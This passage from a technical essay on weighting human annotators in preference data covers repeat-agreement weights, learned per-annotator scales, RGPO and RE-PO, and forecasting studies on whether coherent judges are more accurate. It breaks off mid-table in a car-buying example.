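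Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how the score should become a weight. They mention a cut-off, a straight line and an S-shaped curve. Using the raw score is generous to guessers, who repeat half their answers by luck and would therefore keep half a vote. A better conversion is possible if one accepts two assumptions: that an annotator picks their favoured response with the same probability $q$ on every pair, and that the favoured response is the right one. Repeat agreement $R$ then determines $q$, because

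$$2R-1=(2q-1)^2$$

and the best weight for settling a vote between independent annotators is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| Repeat agreement | Chance of picking the favoured response | Raw weight | Best voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 58% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 82% | 90% | 0.82 | 2.20 |
| 90.5% | 95% | 0.91 | 2.94 |

An annotator who repeats 82% of choices counts 1.4 times as much as one who repeats 58% with raw weights, and 2.6 times as much with the best voting weights. But this depends on the second assumption. Ben would get an infinite weight because he never contradicts himself, even though he always picks the more confident answer.

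Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest lowering the weight of items on which many annotators contradict themselves, measured by

$$\text{ItemReliability}_x=\frac{1}{|A_x|}\sum_{a\in A_x}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

where $A_x$ is the set of annotators who judged item $x$ twice. This fits their own finding that inconsistency varies more between themes than between people. It costs much more to measure, since several people have to judge each item twice.

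Unequal weights also reduce the effective amount of data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of equally weighted annotators is $(\sum_a w_a)^2/\sum_a w_a^2$. If five annotators have a weight of 1 and five have 0.2, the ten count as about 6.9. Losing the equivalent of about three annotators' work is worthwhile only if the discounted annotators were a good deal worse than the rest.

### Learning a scale for each annotator

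A developer who has no repeated items can try to estimate the weights during training. The usual way is to add a scale for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_a(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\alpha_a\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

At $\alpha_a=1$ this is the ordinary model. At 0 the annotator is guessing, and at a negative value the annotator tends to prefer the lower-scoring response.

The scale is not written as a multiplier on the loss, but it works much like one. Suppose annotator $a$ chooses A, and let $\Delta=r_A-r_B$. The force with which this choice pushes the gap upwards is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed:

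$$\text{pull}=\alpha_a\big[1-\sigma(\alpha_a\Delta)\big]$$

When the two scores are equal, the pull is $\alpha_a/2$. This is 0.5 for an annotator with a scale of 1 and 0.1 for one with a scale of 0.2, the same as if the developer had left the second annotator's scale at 1 and multiplied their loss by 0.2.

The multiplier and the scale give increasingly different results as the reward gap between the responses grows. If one annotator chooses A three times out of four, the best-fitting gap on those answers alone is 1.1 whatever multiplier the developer uses. With a scale of 0.5 it is 2.2, because the annotator's unreliability now accounts for some of the inconsistency and the closeness of the responses accounts for less. When annotators disagree, the results are close again. Suppose a steady annotator with a scale of 1 chooses A in six comparisons out of eight, and an erratic one with a scale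 of 0.25 chooses B in six out of eight. Equal treatment gives a gap of zero. The scales give 0.74 in A's favour, and a multiplier of 0.25 on the second annotator gives 0.62.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate these scales together with the scores. They work on simulated robots, where annotators compare two short stretches of movement, but the statistics are the same. Training lowers the loss by moving each scale against its own slope:

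$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\alpha_a}=\sum_{i\in D_a}\big[\sigma(\alpha_a\Delta_i)-y_i\big]\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the current score gap in comparison $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first option and 0 otherwise. If the annotator's choices tend to match the current order of the scores, the scale goes up. If they bear no relation to it, the scale drifts towards zero. If they mostly contradict it, the scale turns negative, and the model then reads each of that person's choices the other way round.

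$\Delta_i$ appears in every term, so close pairs have little effect on any annotator's scale. This has the advantage that an annotator does not look erratic just because they happened to get many close pairs.

But the formula compares an annotator's answers with scores calculated from everybody's answers, not with each other. It will give a value near zero to a guesser, as it should, but also to a perfectly coherent annotator whose criterion is unrelated to the one the others use, such as a person who always prefers the response with better punctuation.

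The data also cannot show which of two opposed camps is right, because reversing the signs of all the scores and all the scales leaves every probability the same. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with equal scales and all scores at zero, which makes the first step of training an equal vote. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In simulations, training found the right order in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who systematically answered backwards, but in none with one reliable annotator and three backwards ones. Across every mixture of reliable, random and backwards annotators in a group of ten, the success rate was about 99% when the reliable ones outnumbered the backwards ones. When the scores instead started at large random values, the success rate with three reliable annotators and one backwards one fell to 36%.

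Coherence matters in these simulations because the size of an annotator's scale depends on how consistently they agree or disagree with the shared scores. The sign depends on which side has more people. An annotator who always answered backwards got a strongly negative scale, which made their answers useful. One who answered backwards only some of the time got a scale near zero or slightly above.

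*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collects clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare questions, uses the same method with different limits. It estimates an offset and a slope for each expert and keeps every slope between 0.5 and 2, so no clinician's scale can be more than four times another's. The stated aim is to remove a little noise while preserving most of the differences between experts, which seems sensible when those differences may be professional disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the separate scales with a function whose parameters the developer estimates jointly with the rewards.

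A scale can also belong to a group. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) divides the score gap by a temperature $u$ that training learns for each group of people with similar values:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A,S)-r(B,S)}{u(S)}\right)$$

$S$ is the set of value groups attached to the judgement, and $u(S)$ is the average of their temperatures. A high temperature has the same effect as a low $\alpha$. But the score $r$ also depends on the group, so a group with erratic judgements gets its own, less decisive scores rather than simply being outvoted by steadier groups.

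Using a scale assumes that careless annotators still get easy cases right, which may be false. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes both a scale between 0 and 1 and an alternative in which the annotator pays full attention with probability $\theta$ and otherwise answers at random. With a score gap of 4, an annotator with a scale of 0.5 picks the better response 88% of the time. An annotator who answers half the comparisons at random picks it 74% of the time, and would stay at about 75% however obvious the choice became. A developer who fits the wrong model will misjudge how much weight the annotator's answers deserve on clear cases.

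### Estimating the answer and the annotators together

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that each case has a true answer, which observers sometimes get wrong, and it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates. Two recent methods for training language models build on it.

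*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies when several annotators have judged the same pair of responses. Each annotator can prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. Annotator $j$ has a table $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that they answer $k$ when the truth is $t$. The estimation is iterative and starts from an initial guess.

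1. For every comparison $i$, work out how probable each possible truth is, given the answers $y_{ij}$ and the current tables:

$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

2. For every annotator, recalculate the table as if those probabilities were correct:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}}$$

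3. Recalculate $\pi_t$, the overall frequency of each truth, as the average of $\gamma_{it}$, and go back to the first step until the numbers settle.

The sums in the second step cover only the comparisons that annotator $j$ judged. An annotator's final reliability is their average chance of answering correctly across the three possible truths. Every round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, but the loop can settle on a local optimum.

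A single vote illustrates the first step, assuming that there are no ties and that A and B are equally likely to be the better response. One annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses A, and two with a reliability of 0.7 choose B. If A is better, the probability of these three answers is $0.9\times0.3\times0.3=0.081$. If B is better, it is $0.1\times0.7\times0.7=0.049$. The probability that A is better is therefore $0.081/0.130$, or about 0.62, so the single annotator outweighs the other two. Adding up the reliabilities would instead favour B, by 1.4 to 0.9. If another annotator with a reliability of 0.7 also chose B, the probability that A is better would drop to 0.41.

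In the next step, this comparison counts as 0.62 of a correct answer for the first annotator and 0.38 for each of the other two, although nobody has checked whether A is better. The first annotator's choice received the higher score because that annotator had agreed with people on other comparisons, and the score is then used to update the annotator's estimated reliability.

The model gives each annotator one table of error rates and has no term for how hard a comparison is, so someone who gets harder pairs than their colleagues will tend to look worse. Huang and colleagues argue that the loop allows for difficulty and so does not unfairly penalise annotators with many ambiguous comparisons, but that seems too optimistic.

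### What RGPO gains, and from which part

After estimating the truth, RGPO removes the comparisons that come out as ties and trains the language model on the rest with DPO or a similar method. It also weights each comparison by how far the annotators agree. Let $P$ be the share of the annotators' total reliability behind A, ignoring those who called a tie. The agreement score $s$ is 1 when everyone picks the same response and 0 when the weighted vote is evenly split, and a further formula turns it into a weight:

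$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde{s}=\tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Since $s$ is never negative, $\tilde{s}$ never falls below one half. With $\lambda=1$, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, and an evenly split one has 0.5, which is still more than half as much. The example above would enter training with A as the winner and a weight of 0.52.

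Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets of judgements about helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreements has 11,824 comparisons with up to six annotations each. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three training methods, and evaluated them on two benchmarks. RGPO beat the same method with a simple vote in 32 of 36 cases, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. The gains ranged from under one point to 20. The largest came with a method called SimPO, which had performed badly on HelpSteer2. One model's win rate there was 12.3% with a simple vote and 25.6% with RGPO, both below the 31.6% it had scored before any preference training.

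An ablation is more informative about weighting. The researchers ran it with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, removing one component at a time.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a simple vote | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Estimated answers, no agreement weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Agreement weights, no estimated answers | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
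| DPO without the least confident answers | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Weighting alone achieved almost nothing and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on two of the three measures. Most of the benefit came from estimating the answers. This step also changed which comparisons stayed in the data, because the share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO thus filters comparisons as much as it weights them. Dropping the answers annotators felt least confident about produced about half of the Arena-Hard gain without estimating anyone's reliability.

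Stronger weighting did not help either. When the researchers used $s$ itself as the weight, so that evenly split comparisons counted for nothing, the length-adjusted result fell to 35.5%, the same as ordinary DPO. They point out that this makes the weights smaller overall, which weakens training in general. But a version that shifted the weights to average 1 reached only 36.4%, less than the 37.5% with no agreement weights. These differences are small and come from one model and one dataset, but they don't support discounting contested comparisons more heavily.

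The reliability scores are somewhat suspect because they partly reflected how much work an annotator had done. On MultiPref they averaged 0.65, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores under 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers used the position of each annotation in the record as a stand-in, treating every first annotation as one person's work, every second as another's, and so on. The six positions do differ in average score and in the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Those differences may be enough to improve the labels, but the gains on HelpSteer2 are not evidence that RGPO can identify the more reliable annotators.

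Finally, in both benchmarks, language models score the trained model by comparing its answers with those of older GPT-4 models. A method that moves a model towards popular judgements will do well if the AI judge's ratings match those judgements. If annotators and the judge both favour confident prose, training a model to write more confidently will raise its score.

### Using the model as a second opinion

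The Dawid–Skene approach needs several people to judge the same pair, and most preference datasets have only one judgement for each. In 2013 Xi Chen and colleagues proposed a model called Crowd-BT that gets round this by combining annotator reliability with Bradley–Terry scores. If $p$ is the probability that A beats B according to the scores, and annotator $a$ reports the true winner with probability $\eta_a$, then the chance that this annotator chooses A is

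$$\eta_a\,p+(1-\eta_a)(1-p)$$

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same idea to language models. For each label, they calculate the probability that it is correct:

$$w=\frac{\eta_a\,p}{\eta_a\,p+(1-\eta_a)(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the language model being trained currently assigns to the annotator's choice. The label then counts as a vote of $w$ for the chosen response and $1-w$ for the other. After each batch, the annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels.

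This changes how surprises affect training. In the ordinary loss, the least expected choices pull hardest. With RE-PO the pull is $w-p$:

| Model's prior chance for the annotator's choice | Ordinary pull | $w$ for an annotator with reliability 0.9 | Pull with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A very surprising answer looks like a mistake and has little influence. The label still pulls weakly towards the annotator's choice whenever reliability is above one half, because $w$ is then larger than $p$ in Cao and colleagues' formula. This contradicts their statement that a low $w$ reverses the training signal.

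On MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. Gains were similar under a second AI judge. The paper's best-known figure, a seven-point improvement for Mistral, comes from other data with no annotator identities, where the researchers treated every label as coming from one imaginary annotator. This setup did not weight annotators against each other, so the whole gain must come from discounting individual labels.

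That seven-point gain also depends on the starting estimate of reliability. With a starting value of 0.9, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, but with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 it reached only about 31%. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the annotator's true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1. However, the proof assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, and producing that match is roughly the purpose of training.

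They acknowledge that RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the language model started out badly misaligned. In the medicine example, suppose the language model gives the more confident answer an 80% chance of being better, and both Anna and Ben start with a reliability of 0.9. If the language model stays fixed and the estimates update fully, Ben's reliability rises to 0.97 after one round, and Anna's falls to 0.75. After three rounds hers is 0.34, so her labels, though all correct, now push the model in the wrong direction.

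### Agreement in place of coherence

Learned scales and latent-truth models both compare annotators with a consensus, which may be other people's answers, shared scores or the language model itself. The term "inconsistent" feedback is often used in papers on these methods, mostly to describe different people giving different answers. None of the formulas includes an annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers.

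The difference is clear if Anna, Ben and Clara each join a large team whose majority sets the consensus, so that reliability is agreement with that majority. In a team mostly like Anna, a latent-truth model does better than a coherence score. It separates Anna from Ben, and it ranks Clara (0.70) above Ben (0.20) even though she constantly contradicts herself. In a team mostly like Ben, it does much worse, because Anna's reliability of 0.20 is so low that the model treats each of her answers as evidence for the opposite answer. A coherence score would at least give her the same weight as Ben.

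Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, agreement is good evidence, since independent mistakes seldom coincide. A shared bias violates the assumption, and the estimation loop then compounds the problem by giving the annotators who have the bias more influence over the next round. The same mechanism reduces the influence of a minority whose preferences are coherent but unusual.

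Random incoherence lowers an annotator's reliability in these models because someone whose answers vary at random cannot agree consistently with any standard. Low reliability can therefore reflect incoherence, a different criterion, too little data, or correct judgments that most people get wrong. To tell whether incoherence is the cause, a developer would still need to ask the same person the same question twice.

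### Selecting comparisons

Some researchers select comparisons instead of weighting annotators. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter comparisons by the gap between the rewards of the two responses. Starting from the Bradley–Terry model, they calculated the average squared difference between the loss on a sample of data and the expected loss. This error was lower when the reward gaps were larger and more consistent. In experiments on three open-source models, reward models trained on the filtered data had better-calibrated accuracy and led to better results after RLHF. Training on the filtered data also improved results with DPO.

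"Consistent" here refers to the reward gaps in the data, not to anyone's repeated judgements. But people tend to repeat their choices more often on pairs with large gaps, so a developer who kept only pairs with high repeat agreement would select similar data.

Lin and colleagues' result is in some tension with Wu's. Close pairs have the noisiest labels, which is a reason to drop them, but Wu's targeted swaps suggest that a reward model also learns a great deal from them. Both could be true. A reward model trained only on clear pairs may do very well when tested on clear pairs and still have little basis for choosing between two good responses, which is the choice it will face most often once the language model has improved.

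### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies weights annotators by their own consistency and then checks whether the reward model improves. RGPO and RE-PO estimate agreement, and both train a language model directly, without a separate reward model. Hosseini and colleagues train a reward model, but with simulated annotators whose reliability they set. Ghafouri and colleagues propose the weighted loss but don't train a model with it, and they call its benefit for reward models an open empirical question.

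The experiment would not be hard to design. A developer could have each annotator judge around 100 pairs of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. The developer could then train four reward models that differ only in their annotator weights: equal weights, weights from repeat agreement, weights from a latent-truth model, and the repeat-agreement weights shuffled at random among the annotators. The fourth model is needed to tell whether a change came from favouring coherent annotators or merely from making the weights unequal. All four sets of weights should have the same average, because smaller weights weaken training whoever receives them.

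Test pairs with an independent answer key, such as factual questions or code that either runs or fails, would show whether the coherent annotators had been right more often. Pairwise accuracy on more labels from the same annotators would be a poor measure, because it barely changed in Wu's experiment and because a model would score higher for sharing the annotators' biases.

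## When coherent judgements are more accurate

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for weighting by coherence rests on a statistical argument and on studies of other kinds of judgement, mostly probability estimates. The statistical argument works if annotators' errors are random, and the studies offer mixed support.

### From repeat agreement to accuracy

Suppose an annotator has a favoured response in every pair and chooses it with probability $q$, whatever they chose last time. They can give the same answer twice by choosing their favourite both times or by slipping both times, so their repeat agreement is

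$$R=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

Solving for $q$ gives the conversion behind the earlier table of voting weights:

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

For example, an annotator who repeats 68% of their choices picks the response they favour 80% of the time. If the favoured response is always the right one, this rate, $q$, is also the annotator's accuracy, and the developer has measured it without an answer key.

The same assumptions also determine the weights. If two responses are equally likely to be right beforehand, a vote from an annotator who is right with probability $q$ multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by $q/(1-q)$. These factors multiply when votes are independent, so their logarithms add, and each annotator's weight is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose an annotator who repeats 82% of choices picks A, and two who repeat 68% and 58% pick B. Their values of $q$ are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which give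 weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The weighted vote is almost tied, and B has a 51% chance of being right.

Weighting can improve accuracy substantially when these assumptions hold. Suppose that in a team of five, two annotators repeat 82% of their choices and three repeat 52%, which implies accuracies of 90% and 60%. A simple majority vote is right 88% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 93% of the time.

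The formula gives a best case because it assumes that $q$ is the same for every pair. Eli, who has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest, also repeats 68% of his choices. The formula gives him an accuracy of 80%, but he picks the right response only 68% of the time even if all his fixed preferences are correct. When $q$ varies between pairs, its average lies somewhere between $R$ and the formula's answer. Remembering an earlier answer also raises repeat agreement without improving accuracy.

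The estimate is least precise for the annotators a developer most wants to discount. With 100 repeated pairs, a score of 58% is compatible with a $q$ between 50% and 80%, while a score of 82% narrows the range to between 85% and 94%.

### When the stable view is wrong

The larger assumption is that the favoured response is the right one. Let $m$ be the share of pairs on which it is. On those pairs the annotator is right when they follow their own view, and on the others they are right only when they slip. Their accuracy is therefore

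$$mq+(1-m)(1-q)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2m-1)\sqrt{2R-1}$$

Two more invented annotators, Farah and Greg, show how badly repeat agreement can mislead. Farah's answers nearly always match her own view, but that view is right on only 60% of pairs. Greg's answers depart from his own view more often, but his view is right on 90% of pairs.

| | Follows own view ($q$) | Own view is right ($m$) | Repeat agreement | Accuracy | Weight from repeat agreement | Weight from accuracy |
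|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 95% | 60% | 90.5% | 59% | 2.94 | 0.36 |
| Greg | 80% | 90% | 68% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |

Weighting by repeat agreement gives Farah about twice Greg's weight, while weighting by actual accuracy would give Greg nearly three times Farah's. Farah would need the right view on about 77% of pairs to be as accurate as Greg.

The formula also shows that low coherence is more informative than high coherence. Repeat agreement limits how far accuracy can be from 50%, and $m$ determines where accuracy falls within that limit. An annotator who repeats 58% of choices can be right at most 70% of the time, while one who repeats 90.5% could be right 95% of the time or 5%. If an annotator's views are wrong more often than right, becoming more coherent makes the annotator less accurate.

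An annotator who always picks the longer response is an extreme case of coherence without attention to quality. Length puts any set of responses in order, so this person will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They will also make the same choice if they are asked again next month, if the responses swap places, or if the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. A reward model could reproduce all their choices by counting words. A developer could detect the habit by asking the annotator to compare a response with a copy padded with empty sentences.

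Steady errors do less harm when different people make different ones. If nine annotators share all of Farah's views, their majority is right about 60% of the time, hardly better than Farah alone. If all nine are as accurate as Farah but their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 71% of the time. If all nine share Greg's views, the majority is right 88% of the time.

A developer who has an answer key for some pairs can use it to work out $m$:

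$$m=\tfrac12+\frac{\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{2R-1}}$$

For Greg this gives 0.9, so he would do much better if he judged each pair several times. For Farah it gives 0.6, so repetition would hardly help and she probably needs clearer instructions. But finding $m$ requires an answer key, and a developer who has one can measure accuracy and base the weights on that directly.

### Weighting forecasters by coherence

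Forecasting researchers have most directly tested whether people with coherent judgements tend to be right. They give more weight to people whose probability estimates are consistent with one another. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) applied this weighting to sports and economic forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) applied it to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The weighting improved the combined forecasts in both studies.

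An experiment by Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, shows how the method works. They asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics. For one topic, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two numbers should add up to the third. Someone who answers 70%, 20% and 60% is 30 points out, and the nearest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%. The incoherence score is the straight-line distance between the two sets:

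$$\iota=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx0.17$$

One common rule turns this score into a weight of $e^{-\beta\iota}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly incoherence lowers the weight. A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1. With $\beta=10$, the person in the example gets 0.18. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) used ranks instead, so that the second most coherent person counts half as much as the most coherent.

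In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) compared several such rules on the students' answers. They first moved everyone's answers to the nearest coherent set, so that any further gain would come from the weights. Weighting then reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with an unweighted average.

That figure is the best result from many combinations of rule, severity and group size. The plain average was also a weak baseline, because when a statement is either true or false, averaging people's probabilities does not reduce the absolute error below that of the average member, however large the group. Measured by squared error, the plain average would have improved with group size.

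Weighting worked better when the students answered related questions far apart than when they answered them together, even though spacing makes people less coherent. Collins and colleagues have a good explanation for this. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100% however far apart the questions are. Someone who is guessing will have trouble matching a number they gave 60 questions ago, but can easily make three numbers add up if they are all on the same page. Coherence is better evidence of knowledge when it is hard to achieve without knowledge. The same reasoning supports leaving a long gap before an annotator sees a pair again.

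The result most relevant to annotator weighting is less encouraging. Collins and colleagues also tried weighting each student's answer to a question by the student's coherence on the other 59. This helped only slightly when related questions were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. Weighting annotators by repeat agreement works the same way, because it uses each annotator's coherence on a few repeated pairs to set their influence on all the other pairs.

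The forecasting evidence therefore gives more support to using coherence item by item. A developer could ask about every pair twice and keep only the answers that match. This would raise Greg's accuracy on the pairs kept from 74% to 85%, but Farah's only from 59% to 60%, since she is wrong in the same way both times. Greg would also have to make twice as many judgements and would lose about a third of his pairs, probably the close ones.

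Collins and colleagues found larger gains in a fictional task about two species of turtle, in which 2,858 people received some probabilities and worked out others. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%, and coherence on one part of the task helped predict accuracy on another. But the right answers in this task followed from the given numbers by Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned coherently from those numbers would be right. Few choices between chatbot responses have answers that can be derived this way.

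Even here, weighting by coherence sometimes favoured inaccurate participants. Four participants answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but very inaccurate. Under severe weighting, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

### Economists and poker players

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, found no link between coherence and accuracy among people with statistical training. They interviewed 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. The men first estimated an American man's lifetime chances of developing prostate cancer and of dying from it. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing these estimates with published figures.

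To measure consistency, the researchers told male economists that 5% of men in a certain group test positive for prostate cancer and that 2.5% have it. They then asked what share of the men who test positive have cancer, and what share of the men with cancer test positive. Both shares count the same men, those who have cancer and test positive. Because twice as many men test positive as have cancer, the first share must be half the second. Answers of 5% and 10% are therefore as consistent as the published figures, 34% and 68%.

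Among the 125 men with complete answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.042). The 24 perfectly consistent men were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5 on the lifetime risks, and the others by a factor of about 2.5. That difference was not statistically significant, but the two least accurate men were both perfectly consistent.

This test is fair in one respect, since consistency and accuracy came from separate questions. But consistency depended on a single pair of answers. The two measures also required different things, since getting the ratio right takes arithmetic, while knowing the lifetime risk of prostate cancer depends on having read about it.

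The sample may also have been too small. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 96.7% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) simulated the survey using their own model of how people estimate probabilities, and found an expected correlation of only 0.086. The survey had a 21% chance of detecting a link that weak, and a study would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance. The survey is therefore good evidence against a strong link, but it would probably have missed a weak one.

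Zhu and colleagues base their own case for a link on an experiment with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online poker community. Participants estimated how often three-card combinations would come up in 1,000 deals. Some questions came in sets of three that together covered every possible outcome, such as cards of one, two or three suits, so each set of estimates should have added up to 1,000. Participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn.

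The researchers never took coherence and accuracy from the same set of answers. Random noise makes a set of estimates both less coherent and less accurate, so using the same answers would have produced a correlation automatically. With six sets of questions, they could compare coherence on one set with accuracy on another in 30 ways. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 of these comparisons for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and significantly negative in none. (The 30 comparisons overlap, so they are not 30 separate confirmations.)

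One of their additional measures resembles the rewording test for annotators. Each card question had a ball question with the same answer, and the researchers measured how far apart a person's two estimates were. Among experts, this inconsistency correlated at 0.37 with inaccuracy on other questions. The correlation was 0.28 among novices and 0.06 among occasional players, and neither was clearly different from zero. Even among experts, inconsistency accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy.

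Zhu and colleagues suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. In their model, someone who thinks of $N$ cases, $M$ of which fit the description, gives an estimate of

$$\frac{M+1}{N+2}$$

The added constants pull estimates towards 50% when there are few cases. Suppose the true probability is 5%. A person who imagines one case will usually say 33%, and a person who imagines ten will usually say 8% or 17%. If they judge three outcomes that cover every possibility, the one-case person's estimates will add up to 133% on average, and the ten-case person's to 108%. Imagining more cases makes people both more coherent and more accurate, so coherence and accuracy are correlated across individuals. The researchers think that people who imagine more cases may have greater cognitive capacity or try harder.

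The most plausible reason to expect coherent annotators to be more accurate is that someone who reads both responses carefully should be more consistent and more often right than someone who skims. But the model assumes that people imagine cases in their true proportions. An annotator who draws on misleading memories will become more consistent as they recall more of them, but their answer will still be wrong. Cards are also an unusually favourable subject, because the true probabilities are fixed and nobody has an interest in believing otherwise.

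### Steady errors

Noise can play only a small part in an AI judge's errors. Developers often use language models in place of annotators to score responses, and Tiwari (2026) tested two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Each model scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
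| Gave exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Typical spread of the three scores | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Measured against the human average, the more consistent judge was less accurate, though two judges are too few to establish a trend. LLaMA's scores varied by about a quarter of a point between attempts but were nearly 28 points away from the human average. Almost all of its error was therefore systematic, and asking it 100 times would have changed little. Its performance also depended heavily on the subject, with a correlation of 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics.

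Perfect repetition is easier for a language model than for a person, because developers can turn down the randomness in its output. The responses also came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, and stronger judges may match people better. The result is best read as showing only that a judge can have almost perfect repeat agreement and still be a poor guide to what people think.

A developer might use coherence to filter the evidence itself, rejecting labels that clash with what the reward model already predicts. Trpin and Justin simulated a similar policy in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. Their agents know how a few events, such as clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, are related, and estimate the probabilities from repeated observations. Some agents use all the evidence they receive, while others reject evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent.

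One of the measures of coherence divides the probability that several statements are all true by what that probability would be if the statements were independent. Suppose a restaurant has a 50% chance of being crowded, a 50% chance of being noisy and a 40% chance of being both. The measure is then $0.4/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 1.6$. A value above 1 means that the statements support each other. The simulations gave much the same results with two other measures.

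Rejecting evidence helped agents when much of it was wrong at random. It led them away from the truth when there was little noise or when the errors were all in the same direction. Trpin and Justin illustrate both outcomes from the history of physics. In 2011 an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted it because it contradicted relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable. But Robert Millikan's 1913 figure for the charge of the electron was slightly off because he had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. For decades, other physicists played down better measurements that disagreed with his.

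A developer may not be able to tell whether a surprising label is a misclick or the correct judgement of the only pharmacologist on the team. Filtering by coherence is safer once the reward model is roughly right, and riskier early in training or on subjects where most annotators share a mistake.

### When a less coherent method does better

So far, the coherent but inaccurate person has just held a wrong view. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that trying to be more accurate can make people less coherent. He claims only that this often happens to people with limited time and attention, who have to rely on shortcuts.

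His main example is a person buying a car. The simplest rule is to buy the cheapest automatic car and consider safety only if prices are equal. This rule is transitive, but a buyer who follows it will take a dangerous car to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
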